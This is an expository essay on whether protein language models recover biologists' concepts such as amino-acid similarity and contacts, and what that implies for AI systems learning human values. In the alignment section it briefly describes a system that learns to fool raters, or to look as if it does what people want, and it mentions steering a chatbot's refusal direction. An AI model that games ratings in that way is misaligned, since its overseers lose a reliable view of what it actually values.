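# What scientific AI models' rediscovery of expert concepts implies for learning human values

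## The argument from scientific concepts to human values, and how recovery is tested

Biologists, chemists and physicists now train large neural networks on raw scientific data, such as protein sequences, stretches of DNA, molecules and the paths of moving bodies. The networks usually learn by predicting a missing piece of the data or the next piece. A foundation model is a large model trained this way on broad data, which engineers then adapt to other tasks. Nobody labels the data with the field's concepts, but researchers have sometimes found internal versions of concepts that scientists already had inside these models, which is what "recovery" of a concept means. In other cases the model predicted well but researchers could not find the concept.

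An early example comes from proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so two amino acids far apart on the chain can end up side by side. Biologists call such a pair a contact. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues examined models trained only to predict amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Components of these models called attention heads set how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position. In one model, a single head put 63.2% of its attention on contacts, although contacts make up only 1.3% of the amino acid pairs in the data.

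If a model that only predicts amino acids ends up with a concept from biology, should we expect a model that predicts text to end up with our concepts of right and wrong? Human writing is full of normative concepts such as harm, fairness and loyalty, which concern what is good, bad, owed or permitted. The question matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because a system that already contained a good version of these concepts might need only a little more training to act on them. Evidence either way has to come from inside the models, since two models can make the same predictions through quite different internal processes.

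### Training by prediction

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the words "New Orleans is in" to explain how language models are trained. The model gives a probability for every possible next word, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To do this, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then rewrites these lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. By a middle layer, the activations at "in" may already carry the information that the city is New Orleans.

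During training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Protein models learn in much the same way, with amino acids in place of words. Chatbots are trained further on people's ratings of their answers.

This procedure includes no explicit concepts, and some sceptics infer that a system which only predicts sequences cannot really represent anything about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means a system uses to reach it. Natural selection favours reproductive success, yet the humans it produced track what is true, at least in some domains some of the time. Whether a given predictor contains a given concept is therefore an empirical question.

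### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The simplest tool is the linear probe. For example, a researcher feeds the model several thousand true and false sentences and records the activations *h* at one layer. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. If the formula also works on sentences not used in the fitting, truth is decodable at that layer.

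*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes several ways probes can mislead. A flexible probe can compute a property itself from partial information, so the survey recommends using simple probes and a control, which means fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracting its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real task. A failed probe doesn't show that the concept is absent, because the model may hold it in a form that no linear function can detect. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it.

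A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid that restriction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations *h*, re-expresses them as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds *h* from *z*. Its training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt version and the term with λ penalises large or numerous active entries. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting the inputs that switch it on. They might find one feature that responds to "bank" in texts about finance and another that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers.

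The method has known defects. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A general feature can also fail to activate on inputs that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not respond to "short" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. So failing to find a feature for a concept is rather weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

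Both tools only observe. An intervention changes the activations and records what happens to the output. To delete a concept that a probe has located, the researcher subtracts the part of *h* that lies along the probe's direction,

*h′* = *h* − (*h·w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and lets the model carry on from there. If it now writes "the dogs barks" after the deletion of grammatical number, it was relying on that information. Activation patching instead copies part of the activations from one input into the model's run on another, to see whether the answer moves towards the answer for the source input. Steering adds a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations. The average difference between a chatbot's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it fulfils gives one such direction, and adding or removing it can strongly change how often the chatbot refuses.

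Intervention results can also be misleading. If a deletion changes nothing, the model may just hold the same information elsewhere. A steering direction can change behaviour by disturbing several things at once, so the change does not by itself show that the direction represents the concept the researcher had in mind.

### The four questions

These tools make it possible to put the same four questions to every case, whether the concept comes from chemistry or from ethics.

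1. Is the concept decodable? A simple probe should be able to read it from the activations.
2. Does its structure match the experts' concept? A model with the chemist's concept of an element family should place sodium near potassium and well away from chlorine.
3. Does it survive changes that should not matter? An invariance test alters the input in some way that the concept ignores, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and checks that the reading stays the same.
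4. Does the model use it? Changing the internal value should change the output in the way one would expect from the concept.

A representation counts as faithful if it is decodable, has the right structure and is invariant. Whether the model uses it is a separate question, because a faithful representation may still have no influence on what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein provide a close precedent in their work on when something inside a language model should count as a belief. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence (which includes giving the same answer when a sentence is rephrased), uniformity across subject matters, and use. Their main example shows how a concept can appear decodable but fail on invariance. Other researchers had trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but the training sentences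 included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, roughly what guessing would give. The probes had found one of the many properties that accompany truth in simple affirmative sentences, and a researcher who looks only at accuracy cannot tell these properties apart.

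A small model that counts illustrates the gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count black shapes on a white grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. The model cuts each image into patches and holds a separate set of activations for each patch. It produces its answer from one summary token, which belongs to no patch. In the final layers, a linear probe on the patches that contain shapes can read the total count with more than 90% accuracy, so by the usual standard those patches represent the count. But when Huang and Chang swapped the activations of these patches between an image with two shapes and an image with one, the model's answers did not change.

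The middle layers gave the opposite result. Probes there recovered the count only poorly from the patches with shapes. But when a square appeared in both images, copying its middle-layer activations from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the number of shapes in the image had not changed. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary token collects the information in the middle layers, after which the count remains readable in the patches but is no longer passed on.

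One toy model shows that the two properties can occur separately, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a language model that answers "True" or "False". The study ranks the same sparse autoencoder features twice, by how heavily a probe weights them and by how much a small change to each one shifts the model's answer. Many of the features that the probe relied on had little influence on the answer.

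### Why a predictor might form human concepts

The usual reason for expecting recovery is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners of the same world will arrive at the same high-level concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out a programme for testing it in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of a thing that discards most of the detail and keeps what helps predict other things far away.

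When balls bounce around in a sealed box, any uncertainty about their starting positions, however small, grows as they collide until nobody can say where a particular ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay constant, so they are all an outside observer can usefully know about the system after a while. The ideal gas law rests on this. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting a gearbox's behaviour requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth also imagines an early scientist studying a sled on a slope, who might suspect that the weather, the phase of the moon or a curse on the hill affects the sled's speed. Out of billions of conceivable influences, perhaps a dozen are enough to determine it.

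In symbols, let *X* be the complete state of one thing and *Y* the state of something distant. A good abstraction *f*(*X*) satisfies

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

so that someone who has the summary gains nothing from further detail about *X*. The summary depends on *X* alone, as Callum McDougall points out in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), and this makes it reusable. An astronomer who treats a star as a point mass to predict the path of one planet can use the same point mass for the other planets.

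A predictor with limited memory and computing power therefore saves a great deal of work by storing *f*(*X*) instead of *X*. If noise and chaos in the world determine which details get lost, different predictors should arrive at much the same summaries. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig and colleagues offered a similar but more local explanation for the attention to contacts. Amino acids that touch are more likely to interact chemically, which creates statistical dependencies between them, so a model can better predict one by attending to the other.

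McDougall, following Wentworth, divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that the information about a system that is relevant far away is much smaller than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these small summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems will come to use them. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. In an early simulation, Wentworth built a large network of randomly connected variables and compared distant regions of 110 variables each. The information they shared had between 3 and 10 dimensions, which fits abstractability. But the simulation could hardly test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

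### From trees to values

Wentworth had already applied the idea to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on whether AI systems might turn out aligned without much special effort. He describes a perfect predictor that simulates some humans molecule by molecule. The simulation contains all the information about their values, just as their bodies do, and could predict anything they say or do about those values. But nobody could use it to tell another machine to pursue those values without also specifying which pattern among the molecules the values are. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding, and prediction alone does not supply it.

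Likewise, a molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees but doesn't specify which molecules make up a tree. By contrast, real neural networks with a variety of designs, trained on a variety of data, have a simple embedding of "tree" as one neuron or one direction in the activations of a few neurons. Predictive power cannot explain this. Wentworth argues that real networks lack the capacity to track every molecule, so they have to summarise, and that "tree" is the summary that the world makes available.

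"Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason. Values are a little different because they are a property of humans, not a kind of object. Wentworth compares them to the branching pattern of a tree. The branching pattern is part of the information in the concept "tree", and values should likewise be part of the information in the concept "human". He argues that values can form a neat concept even if they are a jumble of rules of thumb left over from evolution, because trees also evolved and are just as messy inside.

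He concludes from this that there is perhaps a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his remaining doubt is about how to think about properties of natural abstractions, rather than the abstractions themselves.

Having such an embedding would not make a system act on it. For that, Wentworth imagines a further stage of training on data about what people want, but any such data are a proxy. Ratings of a system's answers, for example, record what people approved of at the time, including answers that fooled them, and a capable learner may come to model the rating process instead of the values behind it. But if the learner starts from a network that already has a simple embedding of values, and the data are too noisy to reveal the details of the rating process, the easiest way to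 score well is to use the embedding. One reader of the essay compared this to someone who does not share your language pointing to two power outlets in turn. You will assume they mean power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although the pointing fits both. Another reader, drawing on learning theory, said that a rule that would take a huge number of labelled examples to learn from raw data may take few once the learner has concepts that make the rule short to state.

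The data have to be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal the process that produced them. Wentworth says that no level of data quality may meet both conditions. If the embedding of human values exists, he gives the training step a 10 to 20% chance of success. Multiplying this by his estimate that the embedding exists gives 7 to 14%. He puts the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when people would be relying on such systems to design the next ones. The failure he most expects is that training will optimise a system to look as if it does what people want.

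He later narrowed the claim in the discussion under the essay, writing that nearly everyone he had talked to about it had missed the distinction between the inputs to human values and the values themselves. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other humans, and not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He has called himself agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions, because they vary across cultures far more than the category of trees does. He has also said that the 70% applied to the inputs together with the hypothesis as a whole, and that he would since have raised it to at least 85%. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 essay, which attaches the 70% to an embedding of human values, so anyone who quotes the figure should say which claim it refers to.

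The narrower claim leaves the status of normative concepts unclear. A model could have good concepts of a person, an injury and a promise and still lack any concept of wronging someone. But some concepts with moral content may themselves be inputs. McDougall suggested liberty as an example, since people can share the concept while disagreeing about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for other goods. Wentworth thought, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole.

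### Weaker and stronger versions

How much this helps depends on how strong a version of the hypothesis holds. In the strongest version McDougall considers, a wide range of systems would use roughly the same concepts as humans, and Wentworth's two stages might come close to solving the alignment problem. But McDougall doubts that the two stages would work, because a network able to form a concept of human values could just as easily form a concept of what humans say about values.

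McDougall describes the range of weaker versions using a curve from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, which plots how understandable a model's concepts are against how powerful the model is. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones, but as models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer to people again. If this later rise exists at all, the hypothesis is partly true. A very strong version would add that the curve never falls again, even for models well beyond human ability. He thinks this unlikely, especially in subjects such as quantum mechanics, where everyday experience has given people poor concepts.

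He also takes up a distinction from John Maxwell, who commented on Wentworth's 2021 proposal. Under the *unique* abstraction hypothesis, there is one natural set of concepts, on which humans and machines will both converge. Under the *useful* abstraction hypothesis, the number of good concepts is only limited, so a search through a machine's concepts has a fair chance of finding ours. Differences between human cultures are evidence against the unique version but do little to weaken the useful one. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for instance, steered by imagining a reference island and tracking its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this method. Wentworth himself allows for some variation, since people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he holds that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have the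 concept cannot have versions that differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

A more recent alternative, the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and both have a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look very different. On this view, similar learners under similar pressures will form similar concepts, but the similarity may disappear if the network's design or training changes. The hypothesis leaves open whether "good" is a natural abstraction or a concept that AI systems share with people only within a narrow range of conditions.

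The versions make different predictions about scientific models. If the unique version is right, a model that predicts well over broad data should have the expert's concept, and every accurate model without it is a counterexample. The useful version allows for accurate models that lack the expert's concept if they have another workable one in its place. If concepts are merely convergent, recovery should vary with the network's design and training task, even when the data stay the same.

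## Protein models and the similarity of amino acids

Living things build their proteins from 20 common amino acids, which share a similar core and differ in their side chains, the groups of atoms attached to that core. Leucine and isoleucine have oily side chains made of the same atoms in slightly different arrangements, so a mutation can often swap one for the other without harming the protein. Aspartate carries a negative charge and mixes well with water. If it replaces a leucine in a protein's oily interior, the protein may no longer fold.

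Biologists therefore treat two amino acids as similar when one can readily replace the other, and they have scored this similarity for every pair. The scores provide a useful first test of whether a model has recovered the concept, because researchers can compare the model with a whole table of values instead of a single yes-or-no label.

### The BLOSUM62 table

The standard table is BLOSUM62. *Amino acid substitution matrices from protein blocks* (Henikoff and Henikoff, 1992) derived it from about 2,000 "blocks", each a set of short stretches from related proteins, aligned so that corresponding positions form columns. If two different amino acids appear in the same column, one replaced the other at some point in the family's history and the protein kept working. Henikoff and Henikoff counted every pair in every column. For example, a column with nine alanines and one serine contains 36 alanine–alanine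 pairs and 9 alanine–serine pairs.

Common amino acids will often share a column by chance, so the score compares two rates. Let *q* be the share of all pairs that consist of amino acids *i* and *j*, and let *e* be the share one would expect if amino acids paired up at random. The score is

*s* = 2 log₂(*q* / *e*)

rounded to the nearest whole number. Leucine and isoleucine score +2, which means that *q*/*e* is 2^(2/2) = 2, so they line up about twice as often as chance would produce. Aspartate and leucine score −4, so *q*/*e* is 2^(−4/2) = 1/4, a quarter of the chance rate. These ratios are approximate because of the rounding, and anything from about 1.7 to 2.4 times the chance rate gives a score of +2.

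The 62 in the name refers to a correction for near-duplicates. Within each block, sequences that matched at 62% or more of their positions went into one group, which counted as a single sequence. Without this step, families with many close relatives would dominate the table. The grouping reduced the count from more than 15 million pairs to 1.25 million.

The table works well in practice. When Henikoff and Henikoff used a standard program to line up three enzymes of known three-dimensional shape, the program misplaced 6 positions with BLOSUM62 and 30 with a comparable older table. But the scores reflect which replacements have lasted, whatever the reason, so they do not always follow chemistry. Lysine and glutamate have opposite charges, yet they score +1. Alanine and leucine both have oily side chains but score −1, because they are so common that chance would pair them more often than they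 are paired in the blocks.

### Similarity in the attention of five models

Most protein models learn by filling in blanks. Training hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, usually about 15%, and the model gives a probability for each of the 20 possibilities at every hidden position. Suppose one position in a protein family holds leucine in 60% of the members, isoleucine in 30% and valine in 10%. The rest of the sequence may identify the family without revealing which of the three is hidden. Training penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. The model therefore does best by spreading its probability over amino acids that can replace one another. The same groups recur across thousands of families, so a model of limited size does better if it stores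 the similarity once and reuses it.

*BERTology Meets Biology* contains an early test of whether this happens. Vig and colleagues examined five models that had not been given the BLOSUM62 table in training. They first measured what share of each head's attention went to each amino acid, counting only attention weights above 0.3. Many heads specialised. In TapeBert, the model they studied most closely, 98.3% of one head's attention went to proline, which makes up only 4.6% of the amino acids in the data.

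A head could do this by picking out one amino acid, without any information about which ones are alike. To look for similarity, the researchers described each amino acid by a list of 144 numbers, one for each head in TapeBert, giving the share of that head's attention the amino acid receives. They then calculated the correlation between the lists for every pair of different amino acids. If the heads that attend strongly to leucine also attend strongly to isoleucine, for example, that pair gets a high value. The 20 amino acids form 190 such pairs. Finally, the researchers correlated the values for these pairs with their BLOSUM62 scores.

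| Model | Training sequences | Correlation with BLOSUM62 | Same, with attention shuffled | Highest share of a head's attention on binding sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 31 million | 0.73 | −0.02 | 48.2% |
| ProtBert | 216 million | 0.68 | 0.02 | 50.7% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 2.1 billion | 0.75 | −0.03 | 45.6% |
| ProtAlbert | 216 million | 0.60 | −0.05 | over 50% |
| ProtXLNet | 216 million | 0.71 | 0.21 | 15.1% |

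The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. For TapeBert this is 0.73² = 0.53, so BLOSUM62 accounts for about half of the differences between pairs. We should expect some mismatch even from a model that has learned a great deal about substitution, because BLOSUM62 has only one score per pair, while a model can take the surroundings into account. For example, a replacement that is harmless on a protein's surface may be ruinous in its core.

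The shuffled versions are the same trained models, with the attention weights from each position randomly reassigned among the positions it could attend to. The low correlations in that column show that the agreement depends on where the attention goes, but they do not show what an untrained network would produce. Vig and colleagues tried untrained networks and models trained on scrambled sequences, but neither produced an attention weight above the cut-off, so there was nothing to compare.

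They call all of their analyses "purely associative". They did not alter the attention to see whether the model's predictions for leucine and isoleucine changed, so the result is evidence about whether the model's structure matches the experts', but it doesn't show whether the model uses that structure. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) still cite these correlations, with the same caution, in *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for judging genetic variants.

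The last column of the table concerns binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. One HIV drug, for instance, works by occupying a binding site on one of the virus's enzymes. Binding sites make up 4.8% of positions in the data, but in four of the five models at least one head directs about half its attention to them. Vig and colleagues suggest that a model can use binding sites to identify the kind of protein, because evolution tends to preserve them while the rest of the sequence changes.

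Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The TapeBert head with the most attention on binding sites also directs 83.2% of its attention to cysteine, an amino acid that often holds metal atoms in place. A head that only picks out cysteine would attend to many binding sites without distinguishing them from other positions.

The binding-site result also depends more on the model than the substitution result does. ProtXLNet, which learns by predicting amino acids in many orders instead of filling in blanks, matches BLOSUM62 about as well as the others but directs far less attention to binding sites. Vig and colleagues could not tell whether its design or its training was responsible. One would expect this kind of variation if concepts are merely convergent, although a model could also hold information about binding sites outside its attention.

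### Features inside ESM-2

More recently, Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders directly on the activations of the smallest model in ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta. This model has six layers and represents each amino acid by 320 numbers per layer. The autoencoders turned these into 10,240 features per layer.

To find out what the features stood for, they used Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label the parts of proteins. They took 433 kinds of label as concepts and measured how well each feature picked out each concept with the F1 score,

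F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that have the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature, but that definition gives narrow features very low scores. One feature responds to just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.011, so its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a region as found if the feature responds anywhere inside it, which raises this feature's recall and F1 to 1. A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set.

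In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, together covering 143 of the 433. The model's individual neurons did much worse, with at most 46 matches per layer and 15 concepts covered, presumably because each neuron helps represent several unrelated things. Bulloni and colleagues give a lower count of 2,309 features for the same 143 concepts. A revised version of *InterPLM* adds that an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the model above, captures substantially more concepts.

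The matching rule is generous, since a feature that responds to two telltale positions gets full credit for a whole domain. A match shows that the model can recognise the domain, but not that it represents where the domain begins and ends. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values of ESM-2's parameters and trained new autoencoders on the resulting network. They found hundreds of features for individual amino acids, but none for any Swiss-Prot concept. A feature for leucine is no evidence that the model has learned anything, because the identity of each amino acid is already in the input and survives even in a scrambled network. A feature for a binding site is much better evidence, since no such features appeared after the shuffling.

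Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of its features. Collagen, the main protein in tendons and skin, has a glycine at every third position, and three of the features respond to this pattern. The researchers gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a gap three places later, then raised the three features only at the glycine. The model's probability of glycine in the gap went up. When they raised features that respond to glycine in general, only the prediction at the altered position changed. So the model uses its features for the repeat, but this is a very simple pattern. They chose it because the effects of changing more complex concepts are hard to measure.

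It is less clear how invariant the features are. A public review of *InterPLM* raised the questions of how stable they are when the sequence varies and whether a binding-site feature changes in related proteins that have lost the function. If the feature stayed active in those proteins, it would be detecting family resemblance rather than binding.

Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the features across all layers. Some of the other features may reveal labels missing from the database. One feature responds to a short pattern called the Nudix box. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, Simon and Zou found only one that wasn't labeled as having the pattern, and another database lists the pattern for that protein. The reviewers replied that a simpler search for similar sequences could probably supply such labels. BLAST, the usual program for that search, uses BLOSUM62 by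 default.

Other unmatched features may correspond to patterns that biologists have not catalogued. Identifying short functional patterns by experiment is slow, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one major database held only about 350 in 2025. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, hypothesise that features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function play a role in unknown mechanisms.

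There is some evidence that many unmatched features follow a regular pattern. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features from examples and then use its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The typical correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.72, and it depended very little on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. But Claude also saw database information about each protein, so it may often have succeeded by recognising the protein's family. An autoencoder's features also vary from one training run to the next, so some of the unmatched ones may be products of the autoencoder rather than concepts in ESM-2.

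### Why amino acid similarity is an easy case

BLOSUM62 was itself calculated from protein sequences. Henikoff and Henikoff built their blocks from protein families catalogued in Prosite, a database keyed to the sequences in Swiss-Prot. Three of the five models that Vig and colleagues examined were trained on UniRef100, a much larger collection that includes Swiss-Prot's sequences. The models were not given the table, but they were trained on the kind of data from which it can be calculated. The experts and the models therefore partly agree after summarising much the same evidence.

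Henikoff and Henikoff counted pairs in sequences that were already lined up, whereas the models received one sequence at a time and had to learn the correspondences between proteins without this important aid. They seem to do this well. Biologists call a position conserved if it changes little across related proteins, and conservation, too, can be calculated by lining up sequences. Bulloni and colleagues report that the activations of a model called ProtT5 predict conservation with a score of 0.596, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Methods that receive the lined-up sequences reach 0.608.

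Still, almost everything about BLOSUM62 makes it easier for a model to recover. The table has only 210 distinct entries, and training a model to fill in blanks directly rewards it for knowing them. The model also doesn't need to infer a hidden cause. Leucine can replace isoleucine because their side chains are similar in size, charge and oiliness, but a model can learn that the replacement is common without representing any of these properties.

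A harder test would therefore compare a model with the chemistry itself. *Characterizing Physicochemical Selection in Protein Evolution with Property-Informed Models (PRIME)* partly does this. It models properties such as oiliness and volume to estimate how much each one matters at each position in a protein, then compares these estimates with the main directions of variation in ESM-2's activations. The best correlation was about 0.19 on average and 0.34 at most. This is weak evidence that ESM-2 has not recovered these properties, because it could represent them along other directions. But the fit is much looser than the one with BLOSUM62.

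Agreement with BLOSUM62 is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the experts and the models both worked from protein sequences. The equivalent in a language model would be learning which words can replace one another. A model could learn that "cruel" and "heartless" fit into many of the same sentences without learning a concept of cruelty that covers acts nobody has described with either word.

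Binding sites are a somewhat better test, because the molecule that binds never appears in the protein's sequence. But curators assign many Swiss-Prot labels by comparing a new protein's sequence with those of proteins already studied, so part of the agreement may again come from sequence statistics. Contacts between amino acids avoid this problem, since biologists can identify them by measuring distances in the folded protein.

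## Protein models and contact maps

A contact map records which amino acids lie close together in a folded protein. For a protein of *L* amino acids, it is an *L* × *L* grid with a 1 for every pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. Most researchers count two amino acids as in contact if they are within 8 angstroms (just under a millionth of a millimetre) of each other. Neighbours on the chain are always close, so only contacts between amino acids further apart on the chain are very informative about the fold. Vig and colleagues required a gap of at least 6 positions, and stricter tests require at least 24.

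Measuring contacts by experiment, for example by X-raying crystals of the protein, is slow and expensive. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues, 2012) reports about 25 million known sequences but only around 85,000 known structures. So biologists worked out how to infer contacts from sequences alone. Every step of their method is explicit, so we can ask whether a model finds the same contacts and whether it finds them the same way.

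### Inferring contacts from related sequences

Suppose a positively charged lysine touches a negatively charged glutamate, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that replaces the lysine with a second glutamate puts two negative charges side by side and weakens the fold. A later mutation that replaces the original glutamate with lysine restores the attraction. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together over evolutionary time, a pattern biologists call coevolution.

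To detect it, researchers start from an alignment of many sequences from one protein family. Let *f*ᵢ(*a*) be the share of sequences with amino acid *a* in column *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*,*b*) the share with *a* in column *i* and *b* in column *j*. The covariance

*c*ᵢⱼ(*a*,*b*) = *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*,*b*) − *f*ᵢ(*a*) *f*ⱼ(*b*)

is zero for every *a* and *b* if the two columns vary independently.

Two positions in a protein can covary strongly without touching, because correlation passes through chains of contacts. Suppose position 1 touches position 2, position 2 touches position 3, and each touching pair has a correlation of 0.8. Positions 1 and 3 will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they are far apart and don't directly influence each other. Ranking pairs by correlation would put this false contact above a real contact with a correlation of 0.5.

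The Potts model, which biologists borrowed from statistical physics, separates direct from indirect correlation. It gives each sequence *s* the probability

*P*(*s*) = (1/*Z*) exp( Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ(*s*ᵢ,*s*ⱼ) )

where *h*ᵢ describes which amino acids position *i* favours, *J*ᵢⱼ describes which combinations positions *i* and *j* favour, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers adjust *h* and *J* until the model reproduces the frequencies in the alignment. In the example, the couplings *J*₁₂ and *J*₂₃ already produce the correlation of 0.64 between positions 1 and 3, so *J*₁₃ can stay at zero. A common shortcut gets the couplings by inverting the table of covariances. The entry for positions 1 and 3 in the inverse is proportional to 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.64, which is zero, as it should be.

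Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues tested the correction on a DNA-recognising part of a bacterial protein (*Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, 2011). Of the 20 pairs with the strongest direct coupling, 19 were contacts, compared with 13 of the 20 pairs with the strongest raw correlation. Across 131 protein families, an average of 84% of the 20 most strongly coupled pairs were contacts. Some pairs that looked like errors were real contacts. One protein works as a ring of seven copies, and three of its strongly coupled pairs were far apart within a single copy but touched across neighbouring copies.

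Shared ancestry also creates false correlations. Closely related species often have the same pair of amino acids because they inherited both from a recent ancestor, whether or not the two positions touch. *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families* (Khatri, Levy and Haldane, 2025) addresses this by dropping one of each pair of sequences that match at more than half of their positions. Other researchers keep similar sequences but give them less weight.

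### Contacts in the attention and predictions of protein models

Most protein language models are given no alignments or structures, yet their attention clearly reflects contacts. Vig and colleagues found that the top head in each of five models put between 44.5% and 63.2% of its attention on contacts, while the background rate was 1.3%. ProtXLNet, which had the lowest figure, put little attention on binding sites, so contacts are the more consistent finding across models. The top heads were all in the deepest layers.

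An attention pattern may have little effect on a model's output. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem with a method they call the categorical Jacobian, which reads contacts from the model's predictions.

1. Run the protein's sequence through the model and record its score for each of the 20 amino acids at every position.
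2. Replace the amino acid at position *i* with another one, *a*, and run the model again.
3. Record how much the score for each amino acid *b* at each position *j* has changed. Call this *J*[*i*,*a*,*j*,*b*].
4. Repeat for every position and every amino acid. A protein of 100 amino acids needs 1,900 substitutions and yields a table of 100 × 20 × 100 × 20 = 4 million numbers.
5. For each pair of positions, condense the 20 × 20 block of numbers into a single strength, by centring the numbers, squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
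6. Subtract the strength one would expect from how strongly positions *i* and *j* respond to everything else. The pairs with the highest remaining scores are the predicted contacts.

For example, if changing a lysine to glutamate at position 10 makes the model favour lysine over glutamate at position 60, the two positions get a high score. Applying the same procedure to a Potts model returns its couplings exactly, so researchers can compare the two kinds of model number by number.

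Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of predicted contacts that are real, on the *L*/2 highest-scoring pairs at least about 24 positions apart. Across 1,431 proteins, the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 reached 0.80. A simple coupling model fitted to an alignment for each protein reached 0.67, and a component trained on known structures to extract contacts from ESM-2 reached 0.87.

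They also compared the couplings themselves. The correlation between ESM-2's couplings and those of the alignment method rose with model size up to about 150 million parameters, then levelled off. This is better evidence of shared structure than the precision figures. As *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* (2017) points out, good contact prediction requires only a reasonably accurate estimate of which positions interact, so two methods with rather different couplings could produce similar contact maps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 stores coevolution statistics for thousands of protein families in its parameters.

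*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) describes a method that extracts the contacts with one run of the model per protein instead of about 19 × *L*. The method ranks the attention heads by how well they pick out contacts in ten proteins of known structure, then averages the attention of the best ten heads.

Thorstenson also tested how much of the precision might depend on the proteins having been in the models' training data. Of 553 proteins whose structures became public after ESM-2's training data was collected, only 56 had no close match in a large sequence database. On 29 of these, the averaged heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 reached a precision of 0.459 and the categorical Jacobian 0.369. Precision for the two methods was between 30 and 36 percentage points lower than on older proteins, where the Jacobian had reached 0.733. The 3-billion-parameter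 model's advantage over the smaller one, about 2.8 points on the older proteins, almost disappeared.

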